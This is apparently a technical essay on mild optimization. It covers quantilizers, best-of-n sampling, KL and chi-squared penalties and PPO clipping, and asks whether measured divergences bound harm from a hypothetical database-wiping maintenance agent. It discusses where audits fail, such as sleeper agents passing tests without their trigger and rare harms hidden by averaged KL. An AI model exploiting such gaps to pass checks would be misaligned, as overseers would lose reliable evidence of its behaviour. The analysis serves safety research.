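To build a quantilizer this way, choose a score threshold, draw actions from the base policy until one reaches it, and take that action. Let q be the base policy's probability of reaching the threshold. An action a above the threshold comes out on the first draw with probability β(a), on the second with probability (1−q)·β(a), and so on:

π(a) = β(a)·(1 + (1−q) + (1−q)² + …) = β(a)/q

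This takes 1/q draws on average, so a 0.01-quantilizer needs about 100 times as many samples per job as the base policy.

Designers have to estimate the threshold. If they score 1,000 draws and use the 100th highest score, the true q will usually lie between 0.08 and 0.12, giving a cap between about 8 and 12.5. If they re-estimate the threshold for every job, this variation averages out and the overall cap is 1,000/99, or about 10.1.

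In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) draw N answers and return one at random from the best N/M of them, which requires no separate threshold. Each draw is returned with probability at most M/N, so the cap is M however large N is. The output distribution differs from that of an exact quantilizer by at most 1/N in total variation.

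### Best-of-n sampling

When M equals N, only the top answer is left, and the method is best-of-n sampling. Its density ratio is therefore at most n. The exact distribution appears in the work of Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If no two answers have the same score, then

π(a) = F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ

where F(a) is the base policy's probability of scoring no higher than a, and F⁻(a) is its probability of scoring lower. The first term is the chance that all n draws score no higher than a, and the second is the chance that they all score lower.

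The KL divergence follows if every answer is individually rare. Let u be the fraction of the base policy's answers that score below a given answer. Under the base policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws falls below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and this is also the density ratio. Therefore

KL(π‖β) = E_π[ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹)] = ln n + (n−1)·E_π[ln u] = ln n − (n−1)/n

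The last step holds because uⁿ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under π, so the average of ln u is −1/n.

Best-of-16 sampling has a KL divergence of ln 16 − 15/16 ≈ 1.84 nats. If the one-in-a-million database wipe has the highest score, best-of-16 sampling chooses it just under 16 times in a million. Another policy with the same KL divergence could choose it 16.5 percent of the time, about 10,000 times as often.

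Beirami and colleagues proved that ln n − (n−1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base policy. Many papers had treated it as exact. If the base policy chooses between two equally likely answers, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. When no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For 16 draws and answers no more likely than one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats.

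A quantilizer with q = 1/16 has the same cap as best-of-16 and chooses slightly better-scoring answers. On the proxy reward, it beats a random draw from the base policy 96.9 percent of the time, against 94.1 percent for best-of-16. Best-of-n has the advantage of using a fixed number of draws.

Best-of-n caps the probability ratio at n for each selection. Some systems apply it to successive blocks of an answer, which according to Beirami and colleagues can achieve a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with an n about ten times smaller. But the caps multiply across blocks, so best-of-4 on each of ten blocks allows a ratio of 4¹⁰, or about a million, for the whole answer. Developers also train models to imitate best-of-n output, as Meta did with Llama 2. These models have no cap, for the same reason that Carey's imitation-trained quantilizers had none.

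### The policy that a KL penalty aims for

Training with a KL penalty maximizes E_π[U] − λ·KL(π‖β). The best policy is

π*(a) = β(a)·exp(U(a)/λ) / Z, where Z = E_β[exp(U/λ)]

To check this, solve the formula for U(a) and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

λ·ln Z − λ·KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*.

If the reward has a maximum, this policy does satisfy a ratio cap. An average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, so Z is at least exp(E_β[U]/λ), and

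π*(a)/β(a) ≤ exp( (max U − E_β[U]) / λ )

With a reward range of 1, an average base reward near the bottom of that range and λ = 0.05, the cap is e²⁰, or about 485 million. If wiping the database scores 1 and everything else the maintenance agent does scores 0, the best policy at this λ wipes the database on 99.8 percent of jobs.

The cap can be much lower when high scores are common. Z is at least exp(max U/λ) times the base policy's probability of a maximum score, so the ratio can't exceed one divided by that probability. Suppose a math problem has a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the base policy solves it 10 percent of the time, π* makes no answer more than 10 times as likely, however small λ is. If the base policy solves it once in a million attempts, the limit is a million.

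Soft best-of-n sampling approximates π* by drawing n answers and picking one with probability proportional to exp(U/λ), so the ratio is also at most n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves, for rewards between 0 and 1, that the method's expected reward falls short of π*'s by at most a fraction m/(m + n), where m + 1 is the largest ratio that π* could have. If m is 485 million, this bound guarantees essentially nothing about the approximation with 16 draws. That is an advantage for safety, because the ratio stays at or below 16 even where π* would have a far larger one. The soft version can also be preferable to ordinary best-of-n when the reward model is poor, according to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025).

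### Replacing KL with chi-squared

A chi-squared penalty leads to a far lower cap. If the penalty is λ/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the best policy has the density ratio

π(a)/β(a) = max( (U(a) − t)/λ, 0 )

with t chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. The base policy's average of this ratio is 1, which means that t cannot be lower than E_β[U] − λ. The ratio is therefore at most

1 + (max U − E_β[U]) / λ

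The table compares the two caps for a reward range of 1 and a base average near the bottom of it.

| λ | Cap with a KL penalty | Cap with a chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 21 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 101 |

The same λ doesn't impose equally strict limits in the two cases, but that doesn't account for the difference in how the caps grow. Dividing λ by ten multiplies one cap by about ten and raises the other to the tenth power.

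*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for sampling from the chi-squared policy without any training. The method draws N answers to estimate t, then goes through a batch of draws and accepts each with a probability proportional to its target ratio. If it accepts none, it returns one further draw. The number of draws it needs is roughly the cap times a logarithm. Sampling from the KL-penalized optimum in the same way can take exponentially many draws.

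Their guarantee concerns average reward. Let ε² be the mean squared reward error under the base policy. Squared error is a non-negative cost, so Taylor's bound applies to it, and under best-of-n it averages at most n·ε². The average error is then at most √n·ε. With ε = 0.01 this is 0.04 for 16 draws and 0.9 for 8,192, on a scale where the whole reward range may be 1. The chi-squared method avoids this growth. With a well-chosen λ, it falls short of any comparison policy by at most a constant times

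√(C·ε²)

where C is the average of the comparison policy's density ratio over its own answers. No method that relies on the same samples and scores can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In some cases best-of-n has a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), which is larger when ε is small, even with the best choice of n.

However, the right λ depends on ε and C, which developers usually don't know. In tests with the small language model Phi-3-Mini and the smallest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 5.6 percent relative to the base model, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9 percent. With the largest reward model, accuracy rose by 13.1 percent under best-of-n and 12.4 percent under the chi-squared method. Many of the differences on other tasks were within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues picked the best λ for their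 own method but left n fixed, so a well-chosen n might have narrowed the gap.

Sriraman and Block dispute that best-of-n is inferior. They measure a policy by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which its answer beats one from the base policy. By that measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Their own quantilizer-like method does as well and doesn't get worse as n grows, while the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than theirs. Win rate suits reward models, since they learn from comparisons. But it counts a dull answer and a wiped database as one loss each, so the optimality result gives little assurance about rare disasters.

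### What clipping limits

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, contains something that looks like a ratio cap. It updates the policy on a batch of sampled actions by maximizing the average of

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·A )

where ρ = π_new(a)/π_old(a), and A measures how much better the action scored than expected. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of it. Once a good action has become 20 percent likelier, making it likelier still no longer raises the objective.

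The denominator of the probability ratio comes from the policy that produced the batch. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this policy is not the frozen reference model. Each new batch comes from the updated policy, so increases in an action's probability can compound. An action that becomes 20 percent likelier at every update goes from one in a million to near certainty in 76 updates.

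Clipping doesn't firmly cap how much even a single update can raise an action's probability. It removes the incentive to push the probability ratio past the limit, but it doesn't undo a change that overshoots, and it has no direct effect on actions missing from the batch. Many implementations also clip the ratio for each token separately, so a ratio of 1.2 on each of 1,000 tokens multiplies to about 10⁷⁹ for the whole answer.

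Tighter clipping does not necessarily keep the largest changes small either. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with upper clipping limits of 1.2 and 1.28. With the 1.2 limit, fewer tokens showed a noticeable shift from the base model, but the shifts were larger. *FIPO* (2026) cites a finding that reinforcement learning leaves the distribution unchanged at more than 98 percent of generation steps. The average change over all steps would therefore look small even if the policy had changed a great deal at the remaining steps.

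### Do recent recipes keep the KL penalty?

Training methods used in 2025 and 2026 differ in whether they include a KL penalty. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a relative of PPO that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. Its standard form has both clipping and a KL penalty towards a fixed reference model, as *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) describes. DAPO, an influential variant for training models to reason, drops the penalty and raises the upper clipping limit to 1.28, according to *The Choice of Divergence* (2025). As noted earlier, the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also train without the penalty.

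The reasons for dropping the KL penalty have little to do with safety. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) says that DAPO drops it because divergence from the initial model is acceptable in reasoning training. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics, was trained without the penalty because the policy and the reference model together did not fit in the memory of the two GPUs used.

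Other training methods keep the KL penalty. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for scientific peer review, uses a coefficient of 0.1 and a frozen reference model to prevent over-optimization. In experiments for *APO* (2025), a model trained without the penalty did better on visual mathematics problems at most stages of training but consistently worse on general benchmarks, which suggests that it was forgetting earlier abilities.

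GRPO does not give a useful cap, with or without a KL penalty. If the penalty is left out, the objective does not include the base policy. Adding the penalty implies a cap, but one that is exponential in 1/λ, where λ is the penalty coefficient on the original reward scale. This cap is also hard to calculate because GRPO usually divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, so a coefficient of 0.1 does not correspond to a λ of 0.1.

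### Near access-freeness

Copyright researchers have the closely related problem of letting a model learn from protected works without reproducing them, although any model might produce a similar text by chance. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compares the model with a safe model that never had access to the protected work. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, its divergence from the corresponding safe model is at most k bits.

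They give two versions. With max-divergence, every event E satisfies

π(E) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe(E)

which is a ratio cap of 2ᵏ. With KL divergence they need an extra assumption, that the logarithm of the density ratio stays within a fraction η of its average except with probability δ. The guarantee is then a smooth ratio cap:

π(E) ≤ 2^((1+η)k) · safe(E) + δ

The agent that wipes the database on 1.2 percent of jobs, with a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, shows why the assumption matters. Its log ratio is close to zero on most jobs and about 9.4 nats on the wipes. Either δ must be at least 1.2 percent, or η must be large enough to make the multiplying factor nearly 12,000.

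To build a model with the max-divergence guarantee, Vyas and colleagues split the training data so that each protected work appears in only one half, and train a model on each. For every output they take the lower of the two probabilities, as the pessimistic imitator does, but then rescale the results to add up to one instead of asking a person for help. The cap is

1 / (1 − TV(q₁, q₂))

where q₁ and q₂ are the two models. If each reproduces its own memorized text half the time and they otherwise behave identically, the combined model never reproduces either text, and its largest ratio is 2. The KL version takes the geometric mean of the two probabilities instead of the minimum.

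Each half-model is trained on only half the data, and the cap becomes useless when the two models have little in common. The loss of quality was small in a test with language models of 350 million parameters. Combining the two models token by token slightly lowered their average prediction error, from 3.20 to 3.16 with the minimum and 3.13 with the geometric mean.

A second method filters an existing model. It samples outputs until one has a density ratio of at most 2ᵏ to every safe model. If a fraction ν of outputs passes, the final cap is 2ᵏ/ν and each answer takes 1/ν attempts on average. Vyas and colleagues set k at 500 bits for an image generator that had memorized two pictures. The filter rejected 3.5 percent of outputs, and none of 2,000 images that passed was a copy. A factor of 2⁵⁰⁰ is tolerable here only because a safe model would produce a particular image with a probability of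 around 2^(−7,680). The same factor would not limit an action with a base probability of one in a million, because the bound would exceed 1.

A smoother filter could put a cap on a trained agent. The agent proposes an action, and the filter accepts it with probability

min( 1, R·β(a)/π(a) )

With R = 10, the filter accepts only about one in 1,200 of the wipes proposed by the agent that wipes the database on 1.2 percent of jobs, and it accepts all of that agent's other actions. The filtered agent wipes the database about 10.1 times in a million jobs, and the filter rejects only 1.2 percent of proposals. The filter works only if it checks each action before the action takes effect. It could also reject many long answers, because harmless changes in style may push the ratio of an entire text far above R.

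### The price of consensus

Consensus sampling limits risk to R times the average of the safest s models, and pays for it by sometimes giving no answer. Kalai and colleagues calculate exactly how often. Let Z be the probability that a single round produces an answer, which is the sum over all answers of the average of their s lowest probabilities. After R rounds, the method abstains with probability

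(1 − Z)^R

Suppose two of three models are safe and their overlap, the sum over all answers of the lower of their two probabilities, is 0.2. The method then abstains with probability at most 0.9^R. To guarantee abstention on fewer than 10 percent of prompts, R must be at least 22, so the risk can be up to 22 times that of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method improves on this trade-off between worst-case risk and abstention.

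The limit on risk does not depend on overlap. The limit on abstention does, and it also requires a majority of the models to be safe. If only one is safe, the others can force the method to abstain. Overlap is usually very small for long texts, but it may be much larger for short, tightly specified answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula.

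## Inferring mild optimization from a measured divergence

Suppose the company measures its maintenance agent's KL divergence, gets 0.1 nats, and concludes that the agent optimizes only mildly. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The measured figure is close to the policy's true divergence from the base policy.
2. A divergence that small keeps the density ratio low on harmful outcomes.
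3. The base policy rarely causes those outcomes.
4. The limit covers whole courses of action as well as single steps.

If all four premises are true, harmful outcomes stay rare and the conclusion follows. With KL divergence, premise 2 fails, because a divergence of 0.1 nats allows a database wipe on 1.2 percent of jobs. A ratio cap would repair that premise, but the company would then have to show that the cap holds, and measurement helps much less with that.

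### Estimating the KL divergence

Developers can compute an output's probability under both models, so they know the exact density ratio of every output they sample and lack it only for outputs they don't sample.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the usual estimate, the average log ratio of the sampled outputs, is unbiased but noisy, and can be negative even though the true KL divergence never is. For the agent that wipes the database on 1.2 percent of jobs, the log ratio is 9.4 on a wipe and −0.012 on every other job. A sample of 100 jobs has a 30 percent chance of containing no wipe, in which case the estimate is −0.012 nats. The company would need about 10,000 jobs to bring the standard error down to 0.01 nats.

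Many training libraries use a variant that Schulman proposed in 2020, which adds β(a)/π(a) − 1 to each log ratio. The added term averages zero and keeps the estimate from going negative. But on 100 jobs without a wipe, the variant gives 0.00007 nats, which looks like good evidence that training changed nothing. The variant can also be very unstable when training has made some outputs much less likely, because β(a)/π(a) is huge for those outputs. Amini and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, an early language model, after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews. With one sample per prompt, the plain average gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while Schulman's variant gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54.

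Their own estimator cut the standard deviation to 0.11. At each position in a sampled output, it computes the KL divergence over every possible next token instead of using only the sampled token. This can help a great deal with rare actions. If a wipe depends on answering "yes" to a confirmation question that comes up in every job, one job is enough to measure the full 0.1 nats, even if the agent answered "no". The estimator does less well when the danger starts in a rare situation. Suppose both policies open an administrator shell on 1.2 percent of jobs, and the trained policy then always wipes the database while the base policy almost never does. The estimator detects nothing unusual until a sampled job reaches the shell.

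Developers normally report the KL divergence averaged over many prompts, which can hide a problem confined to a few of them. If one job in 1,000 contains a request that makes the agent wipe the database every time, the average KL divergence is 0.014 nats, but the expected harm is about 1,000 units per job.

Outputs that are extremely unlikely under the base policy can also distort the estimate. A policy that produced Kwa and colleagues' extremely improbable high-scoring string once in 1,000 answers would have a KL divergence of at least 1.3 nats. A sample of 3,000 answers would have a 5 percent chance of not containing that string.

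### The largest ratio in a sample

A ratio cap limits the maximum ratio, and the largest ratio in a sample is only a lower bound on that maximum. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, proved that no finite number of samples can verify pure differential privacy, which is a cap of this kind. For any number of samples, they can construct two systems that differ only on an event too rare to show up, where one meets the cap and the other far exceeds it. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) proves that estimating Rényi differential privacy is also impossible without further assumptions.

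Sampling can, however, limit how often the policy exceeds the cap. Suppose the company draws N outputs from the trained policy and none has a ratio above R. If the policy exceeded R with probability p, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, so with 95 percent confidence the policy exceeds R with probability below 3/N. This is a smooth ratio cap with δ = 3/N, so the earlier bound for harms of at most B units becomes

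E_π[c] ≤ R·E_β[c] + (3/N)·B

For the maintenance agent, with R = 10 and a worst harm of a million units, the bound is as follows.

| Jobs sampled, none with a ratio above 10 | Policy's probability of exceeding 10 | Bound on expected harm per job |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,010 units |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 110 units |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 units |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 11 units |

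The agent that wipes the database on 1.2 percent of jobs would almost certainly fail the smallest of these tests, since 3,000 jobs would include about 36 wipes. An agent that wipes it once in 10,000 jobs, or 100 times as often as the base policy, would pass that test about three times in four. The company doesn't have to choose R in advance, because the 3/N limit still holds if it uses the largest ratio in the sample as R.

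If the company can recognize every kind of harm, it can get similar figures without density ratios. For example, if it sees no wipe in 300,000 jobs, it can conclude with the same confidence that wipes cause at most 10 units of harm per job on average. The ratio test is worth the extra work because it also covers harms that the company cannot recognize or has not thought of.

Both tests are reliable only if the sampled jobs resemble the real ones. A sleeper agent, which developers have trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears in its prompt, could pass any number of tests on prompts without the trigger.

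An outside auditor who sees only outputs needs far more samples. According to Gilbert and McMillan, testing a smooth cap from outputs alone takes on the order of 1/δ² samples, and more when there are many possible outputs. With δ at one in 100,000, that is 10 billion samples instead of 300,000. The auditor also can't easily prove that a divergence is large. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester, 2018) showed that no method valid for every distribution can use N samples to certify a mutual information (a kind of KL divergence) much above ln N. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the limit for KL divergence in general. Certifying 20 nats would take about 485 million samples from each policy. Proving that a divergence is small is even harder, because an output that never appeared in the sample could add any amount to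 it.

### Warnings from importance sampling

Importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution using samples drawn from another, has a similar problem. It weights each sample by the ratio of the two densities, so a few very large ratios can make the estimate unreliable.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that importance sampling needs about e^KL samples when the log ratios cluster around their average, which would be about one sample at 0.1 nats. But the database agent's log ratios do not cluster. Under their separate theorem for rare events, estimating how often this agent wipes the database takes about a million base-policy jobs.

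They also show that an estimate can pass a common check, which estimates the variance from the same sample, long before it is accurate. They suggest looking instead at the largest ratio's share of the total, and treating a share below about 1 percent as reassuring. But they give a case where this check fails too. The base policy chooses evenly among a million actions, while the trained policy chooses one of them half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the rest. That one action has a density ratio of about 500,000. A thousand draws from the base policy would miss it 99.9 percent of the time, and every ratio in the sample would then be 0.5.

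Developers looking for large ratios should sample from the trained policy, because half of its draws would be the action in question. They can also average the ratios over draws from the base policy. The true average is always 1, so an average of 0.5 means that half of the trained policy's probability is on actions missing from the sample. For the database agent the average would be 0.988, but with long outputs the ratios vary so much that a shortfall of 1.2 percent would probably be indistinguishable from noise.

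*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) fits a standard model of extreme values to the largest ratios, the top 300 when there are 10,000 samples. The fit gives a number k, and the average of the ratio's α-th power is finite only if α is below 1/k. A k below 0.5 therefore indicates a finite chi-squared divergence. The paper recommends a warning when k is above 0.7. *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide for gravitational-wave researchers, uses the same thresholds and notes that k can be negative when the tail falls off faster than a power law. In the fitted model, a negative k means that the ratio has a maximum, as it would under a ratio cap.

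This diagnostic extrapolates from the ratios in the sample, so it can detect a gradual trend towards large ratios but not an isolated action with a large ratio. A sample of 10,000 base-policy jobs would almost certainly contain no wipe, and nothing in it would suggest a heavy tail.

Measuring a stricter divergence has the same problem. Rare, very large ratios dominate the chi-squared divergence, as *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes, so an estimate that misses them can be far too low. The database agent has a chi-squared divergence of about 142, nearly all of it from wipes. An estimate from a sample of its jobs that contained no wipes would be about zero.

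### Looking for rare outputs

Several research groups have tried to estimate the probability of a rare output with fewer samples than counting requires. A company could estimate the density ratio of a specified harmful outcome by applying such a method to both policies and dividing one result by the other.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer and extrapolated from the ten highest values. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but a method that can be off by a factor of ten cannot verify a ratio cap of 10.

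Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Earlier methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and gave an estimate of zero, while another method tended to overestimate. Their method splits a rare event into successive stages. For example, six stages with a probability of one in ten each give a total probability of one in a million. This was often more accurate than the best earlier method, but overestimating scored better when underestimates were penalized heavily. All the tests used transformers with at most four layers and concerned a single specified token.

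Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, pair a model with a version of it whose tendency to refuse has been removed. They blend the two, measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, and extrapolate back to the original. For Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this identified the requests it would occasionally grant with up to 30 times fewer samples. A commenter pointed out that the two versions may fail in different ways. If the unsafe version insults users only with "numbskull", but the original more often uses "buffoon", the extrapolation will miss the "buffoon" insults.

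Developers can also search directly for outputs that training has made likelier. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* takes the change that training made to the model's token scores and exaggerates it. In terms of probabilities, each token's new probability is proportional to

π(a) · ( π(a)/β(a) )^α

where α sets the strength, so tokens with large density ratios gain the most. In one experiment, a model fine-tuned on data that included 5 percent bad medical advice gave harmful replies to a test question once in 10,000 attempts, and the amplified model did so once in 30. An output found in this way can prove that a policy breaks its cap, because developers can then compute its exact ratio. Finding nothing proves much less, and Goodfire warns that the method does not measure how common a behaviour is.

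### From the measurement to the harm

Goodfire also provides a real example of how much behavior can change within a small KL divergence. Before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the small open model OLMo 2 1B refused a request for a hurtful message in all 50,000 attempts. After training, it complied about once in 100 attempts. By the 3/N rule, its original compliance rate was probably below 3 in 50,000, which means training probably made compliance at least 160 times more likely. The KL divergence on that prompt could still be as little as 0.04 nats. The message was only a rude remark about a birthday party, but the calculation would be the same for a more harmful one.

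Measured divergences are often far above 0.1 nats. Amini and colleagues measured 6.76 nats for GPT-2, and a policy with that divergence could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome to 54 percent.

Premise 3 needs its own evidence because any error in the estimate of the base policy's harm is multiplied by R. If the company has seen 3,000 base-policy jobs without a wipe, it can only say that the wipe rate is probably below one in 1,000. With R = 10, that makes the first term of the bound 10,000 units. To make that term as small as the sampling term, the company needs R times as many jobs without a wipe from the base policy as from the trained one. Years of records might include that many, but if the records describe human engineers and the base policy is a model that imitates them, imitation errors could make the model more dangerous than the engineers.

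For premise 4, the company must compute each ratio over a whole job, since ratios multiply across steps. A test of 3,000 jobs with 1,000 steps each therefore counts as 3,000 samples, not 3 million. The commenter on Pernice and Aranguri's post suggests enforcing the limit instead of inferring it. At each token, the system cuts back any probability that exceeds a chosen multiple of a trusted model's probability. The system also tracks the product of these multiples and switches to the trusted model for the rest of the job once the product reaches the overall cap, which guarantees that the job stays within the cap.

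### When a large ratio is harmless

A large KL divergence does not show that a policy is maximizing. Suppose training leaves the agent's work unchanged but makes it end every report with a phrase that the base policy uses once in ten million reports. The agent's KL divergence from the base policy is then 16.1 nats, and its largest density ratio is at least 10 million. By both measures, this agent is further from the base policy than the one that wipes the database on 1.2 percent of jobs, but its expected harm is still 1 unit.

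This agent would fail the ratio test on every sample. The company could avoid that by comparing the commands the agent runs instead of the full text of its output. Treating outputs with the same commands as one action can never raise the largest ratio, and capping the ratio for commands is enough if all the harm comes from commands. If the agent writes its report last, developers can compute the ratio exactly by stopping the calculation before the report. If harmless wording is mixed in with the commands, they would have to add up the probabilities of every text that leads to the same commands, which is rarely practical.

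### A maximizer with a few bits

Another objection is that the cap holds but does not make an agent mild. On this view, a q-quantilizer is roughly equivalent to a perfect maximizer that must specify its strategy in log₂(1/q) bits, which is 6.6 bits when q is 0.01 and about 20 bits when q is one in a million. Alignment researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and found it unsatisfactory, so the critic who made this argument considered quantilizers a failure too.

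The argument for equivalence runs in both directions. Suppose the base policy favours strategies with short descriptions, so that every strategy with an n-bit description has probability at least about 2^(−n). A quantilizer with q set to that probability does at least as well as the best n-bit strategy, because that strategy and all better ones together have probability at least q. Conversely, in a fixed list of strategies drawn pseudorandomly from the base policy, one from the top fraction 2^(−n) should appear within roughly the first 2^n entries, and its position can be given in about n bits.

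This shows that the two agents get similar scores, but Taylor's bound is about harm. A list for q = 0.01 has about 100 entries. If wiping the database is the highest-scoring entry, the restricted maximizer wipes it on every job, while the 0.01-quantilizer wipes it at most once in 10,000 jobs. If the list is a fresh draw from the base policy for each job, the restricted maximizer is best-of-100 sampling and has a ratio cap of 100, the same as the quantilizer's. A limit on bits is therefore as safe as quantilization when the bits are used to select among fresh draws from the base policy, but it has no such guarantee when they can encode any short program.

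The objection is right that a cap can permit strong optimization. If the base policy launches an unrestricted maximizer with probability q or more, a q-quantilizer may launch one every time. A base policy that writes random programs would give a 20-bit program a probability of about one in a million, so even a cap that looks fairly cautious could be too loose. Human behaviour is different, since a plan can have a very short description even though people almost never carry it out.
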